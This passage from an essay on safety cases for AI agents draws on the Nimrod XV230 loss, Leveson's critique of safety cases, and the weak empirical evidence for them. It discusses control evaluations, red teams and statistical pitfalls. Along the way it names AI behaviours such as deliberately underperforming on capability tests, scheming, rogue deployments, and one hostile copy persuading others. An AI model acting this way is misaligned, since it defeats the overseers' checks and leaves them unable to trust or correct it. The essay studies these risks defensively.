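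If OpenAI had linked a claim of isolation to its incident records, the software could have flagged that claim after the observation in late May, about six weeks before the breach. People would still have had to decide whether to stop the tests, but resuming them on 7 July would have been harder to justify with the claim still marked as false.

The harder problem is how long reassessment takes. In the outline for the training-data agent, software could recheck Goal 10 every hour by comparing records, and it could keep parts of Goals 11 and 12 up to date from alert queues and drills. Goals 5 to 9 depend on human judgement, so when a new model arrives, software can mark them as out of date within seconds, but people need weeks to reassess them. Suppose a company gets a new model every ten weeks and the reassessment takes four. For 40% of the time, it must either keep the newest model from its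 staff or operate without a valid safety case. Better software for managing the case would make this choice more visible but wouldn't remove it.

The company can reduce this problem by writing a safety case that covers a range of models. It could test its control measures against a red team much stronger than the present agent, and state that the case covers any model up to a certain score on a private set of attack tasks. A successor below that score would need only the quick checks. A successor above it could start with fewer permissions, fewer copies and more human review of its work until the red team could match its ability. Similarly, a nuclear plant's operating rules let staff adjust the plant within limits without writing a new safety case. However, this approach depends on scores that reflect a model's real ability. If a model above the limit deliberately scored below it, the case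 would wrongly cover that model.

A company that updates its safety case through frequent small edits may keep every claim consistent with the latest data, yet go a year without anyone reading the whole argument. British nuclear operators do major reviews every ten years for this reason, but that is much too long for a company whose agents can change several times a year. A full reading every six months, and before deploying any model that exceeds the tested range, would be more sensible. Companies will also be tempted to have AI agents write the updates. Agents could do much of the clerical work, but a control-based case assumes that they may be hostile, so they should not edit the argument for keeping them in use.

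Claims could also have an expiry date. For example, the claim that the red team is as good as the agent might lapse after 90 days or when the next model arrived, whichever came first, unless a named person renewed it. Agents that depended on a lapsed claim would automatically lose their access, so they would stop if staff were too busy to reassess the case.

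## Whether safety cases make systems safer

Judging AI companies against nuclear operators and railways makes sense only if safety cases work in those industries. Sixty years of use is some reason to think they do, but hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases make systems safer. In the best-known failure, a British military aircraft caught fire in mid-air about 18 months after work on its safety case ended.

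### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire on a mission over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started low in the fuselage, in a bay that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and touched a duct at about 400°C. The original duct dated from about 1969, and the refuelling equipment from about 1989.

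Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He thought the safety case had been the best chance to find these design flaws, and that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a privatised former part of the ministry, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

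The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both. The summary also says that at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later graded H73 as "tolerable".

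The hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 was on the hazard list. Anthropic's Claim 7 is that its list of threats is good enough, but even a complete list would not have saved the aircraft, because nobody properly assessed the hazards on it.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, should have noticed the problems in BAE Systems' work. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* names the QinetiQ manager who signed off reports he had not read, or approved others doing so. The safety case would still have passed a check that looked only for an independent adviser.

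Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was in progress. METR used a milder version of this reasoning when it based its agreement about Claude Opus 4.6 partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such experience is good evidence about frequent harms but weak evidence about rare ones.

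### Paper safety and the call for shorter cases

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was any good. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped write the Nimrod case, and very few there knew it existed.

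A former railway inspector had already made similar complaints at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also warned about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort. Tim Kelly, who helped develop the notation at York, had warned that people are "dazzled" by coloured, hyperlinked diagrams.

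Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases. He recommended a single concise case for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and backed by one register of risks. The armed services or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to call these "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. *Nimrod Review*, a statement of December 2009, says the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later considered the name "risk cases" and rejected it.

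AI companies mostly write their own safety arguments, so they avoid the problem of distant consultants. Length could still be a problem, since one of Anthropic's safety reports is 186 pages long. The review's advice about operators also applies. If a safety case claims that reviewers will read serious alerts within an hour, those reviewers should help write that part of the case.

### Leveson's objection

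Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks safety cases have a problem that better execution would not fix. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" narrowly to mean an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that someone can always find such an argument, and some evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people whose goal is to prove safety will tend to find that evidence convincing. She concludes that authorities should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

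Leveson's remedy is to have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, rather than argue that it is safe. She describes how analysts who were not advocates for a new American missile defence system used STPA, her hazard analysis method, to look for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended. The result is impressive, but it is reported by the method's inventor, and nobody wrote a safety case for the same system for comparison.

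In his Nimrod investigation, Haddon-Cave blamed the accident on design flaws, budget cuts, years of reorganisation and named individuals as well as the safety case, which he said people had done badly. Leveson also states in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases, which overstates its findings.

Wilkinson, the former offshore regulator, wrote a rebuttal of her 2011 paper, which had claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He pointed out that she gave no source for this and that the published North Sea figures did not support it. He accepted her point about confirmation bias but thought she had overlooked the usual protection against it, a strong regulator that challenges the case. The Nimrod had no such regulator. QinetiQ was supposed to advise the ministry, which was responsible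 for both flying the aircraft and approving it.

Leveson also compared safety cases with the detailed rules the United States uses to run its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replied that such rules suit submarines because one organisation runs a fairly uniform fleet, whereas oil platforms differ from one another and belong to many companies. AI agents are more like the platforms, since companies build them differently and replace them every few months. However, Wilkinson's answer to the problem Leveson raised depends on a regulator, so it doesn't help an AI company that has none.

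In a 2014 mailing-list exchange with Leveson, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin disputed the diagnosis, arguing that "confirmation bias" was the wrong term. Leveson replied that he was using his own unusually narrow definition. Ladkin did agree that readers who face hundreds of pages they only half understand may end up taking the conclusion on faith. He also cautioned that an argument with many gaps doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Many systems with poor safety cases have turned out to be acceptably safe. Similarly, the six reviewers who found gaps in DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the argument did not justify deployment, but the model may still have been harmless.

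Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to keep the safety case and remove the bias. His example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the writer of the case sets out to discover whether that is true. The next level has one claim for each hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection). The writer then has to look for reasons to doubt the argument so far, and deal with them, before adding another level. Outsiders review the case once it is ready, and can also review it several times during development. Hawkins keeps the argument about hazards separate from the arguments about staff competence and the quality of the evidence, so that readers can find the hazards. He thinks the existing notations are good enough but people use them badly. By his account, ineffective safety cases are much more common than good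 ones.

### What studies have found

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) asked whether anyone had shown that safety cases are worth what they cost, and concluded that the empirical evidence is weak. This is a frank admission from researchers at York, where GSN originated.

A 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined what it means for assurance cases to "work". It collected seven claims that supporters make. Some are about safety, for example that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Others are about administration, for example that they clarify who is responsible for what or make certification more efficient. The study relied entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience, and very little of the literature was systematic research. Reports of big projects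 that used safety cases successfully, such as the Channel Tunnel, amount to detailed anecdotes.

Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but engineers who have spent a year writing one have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. Their evidence is therefore exposed to the same bias that Leveson finds in the method itself. There is slightly more evidence for Britain's offshore regime. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

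Disasters are too rare for accident statistics to show whether safety cases make systems safer. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. In the 30 years after safety cases become compulsory, the expected number of disasters is 0.75 if they work and 1.5 if they do nothing. The chance of no disaster is e^−0.75, or about 47%, if safety cases work and e^−1.5, or about 22%, if they do nothing. Thirty years without a disaster would be only about twice as likely if safety cases work. On the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, this evidence scores about 0.36, far below the 0.82 for a clean autumn trial at the level crossing. The industry's technology, staff and inspectors would also have changed over 30 years, and any of these changes could explain the result.

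Most safety activities have the same problem, so Habli and colleagues propose comparing safety cases with the alternatives. They sketch a study of aircraft software in which one team writes a safety case in GSN, another keeps a detailed hazard log, and a third produces the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would find out how well each team understood the ways its software could contribute to a hazard, and then count safety events over five years of operation. The study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

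Two hypotheses have been proposed for a study of whether better safety cases make systems safer. The first is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the software that controls the wheel brakes on an ordinary airliner. The second is that such an argument would reduce the number of safety events for software that steers an aircraft along a taxiway without a pilot. The reasoning is that a well-understood problem with a familiar solution needs less argument than a new problem with a new solution. This fits the record of civil aviation, which has become very safe mostly without explicit safety cases. If the second hypothesis is right, safety cases should help most with systems like AI agents. Adopting them is a reasonable choice for an AI company, but nobody has tested either hypothesis, and there is no proof that the method works.

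Habli and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether a case study comes from a real industrial setting or merely illustrates a method, because an illustration can't show that the method works elsewhere. By that standard, Hawkins's simplified insulin pump example illustrates his approach but is not evidence that it works. The same is true of nearly all published sketches of AI safety cases.

### Whether AI companies should write them

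Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. They would need to protect their models against the most capable attackers and deal with the risk of scheming, and he doubts they will manage either in time. He also thinks a company that can't make such a case is unlikely to slow down on its own.

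His other objection resembles Leveson's. Greenblatt believes that people reason worse when they set out to write a safety case, because they have to think about why the model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about the risk, whichever way it points. He worries in particular about tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's behaviour if they were bad. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thinks that AI safety researchers generally focus too much on situations in which companies would accept costly and inconvenient precautions.

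Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper with colleagues helped bring safety cases into AI, partly agrees. He has said that publishing a full safety case is more work than it is worth, and that risk reports are a better aim for now. But he has found the exercise useful because it made him consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in deployment, such as one copy of a model turning hostile and persuading the others. That example resembles the ninth threat that Redwood later said Anthropic's risk report should address.

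Companies' actions since then mostly support Greenblatt's forecast. METR found in early 2026 that small rogue deployments were plausible at the companies it examined, and those companies kept using their agents. The main exception is OpenAI's September pause, which lasted less than two weeks.

Risk reports have an advantage over safety cases. A safety case has only one acceptable conclusion, whereas a company can write in a risk report that the risk has gone up, as Anthropic did when it moved from "very low" to "low". But no finding in a risk report obliges the company to do anything. A safety case has to state what level of risk is acceptable, and if the evidence falls short, the system is not supposed to run.

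Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is really objecting to paper safety. They argue that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he asks for. Wilkinson defended safety cases in a similar way when he called the Nimrod's a "seriously flawed safety case model". This defence is partly right, but it makes the method hard to criticise, because defenders can say that any bad safety case was not done properly. If Hawkins is right that most safety cases are ineffective, a company should expect its first few to be ineffective too, and plan for that.

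A better argument for safety cases is that writing one gives other people claims to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case "an instrument for wider challenge". DeepMind's reviewers could object to undefined terms because DeepMind had written down a claim that used them. It is much harder to argue with a company that publishes only its test scores. This benefit doesn't require an unbiased author, but it does require someone competent to read the case, which nobody at QinetiQ had done.

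Researchers can decide what to work on without settling this dispute. Better red teams, records of which agents nobody monitored, and measurements of how quickly reviewers respond would be useful in either a safety case or a risk report. Another safety case template would be useful only if companies start writing safety cases.

### Paying people to defeat the safeguards

A control evaluation seems to answer Leveson's criticism well, because the company pays a red team to show that the safeguards fail, which is what she wants engineers to do. If the ministry had paid a few engineers to find a way for fuel to reach a hot duct on a Nimrod, they would very probably have found one. A red team also can't do what QinetiQ did, because it has to carry out attacks to have any results to report.

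This protects against bias for the safeguards the red team attacks, but the company can still be biased in how it uses the results. Suppose the control measures let through 1% of attacks. The chance of a clean run, in which all 400 attacks fail, is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%, so one clean run would be good evidence that the true rate is lower than 1%. Now suppose the blue team makes a small change after each failed evaluation, and the company repeats the test until it gets a clean run. If none of the changes makes any difference, the chance of a clean run within ten evaluations is about 17%. Even though the red team tried equally hard every time, a safety case that cited only the last run would be badly misleading. The company should report every run and explain why each change ought to have worked.

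According to Bloomfield and Rushby, AI assurance might address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to communicate its claims. A control evaluation mostly helps with the second problem. The company decides which agents, which kinds of harm and which safeguards the red team will test. If its agents also run on a system that nobody included, the red team will not attack that system, and the result will be the same as if the system did not exist.

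The red team doesn't usually test the safety case's assumptions, such as how the team's skill compares with the agent's or how alert the reviewers will be in six months. People who want the launch to go ahead will tend to make optimistic assumptions about these, as Boeing did about pilots' reaction time.

A company could extend the method by paying a second team to attack the safety case itself by finding unmonitored agents, hazards missing from the list, hazards marked "tolerable" without good reason, and assumptions that are no longer true. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines is a version of this for training runs, and the DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases did the same from outside.

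Someone outside both teams would decide whether to deploy. That person has to judge whether a 0.75% chance of a successful attack is acceptable, and whether the second team's objections are serious enough to delay a launch. In most AI companies today, that person works for the company and answers to people who want the new model in use.
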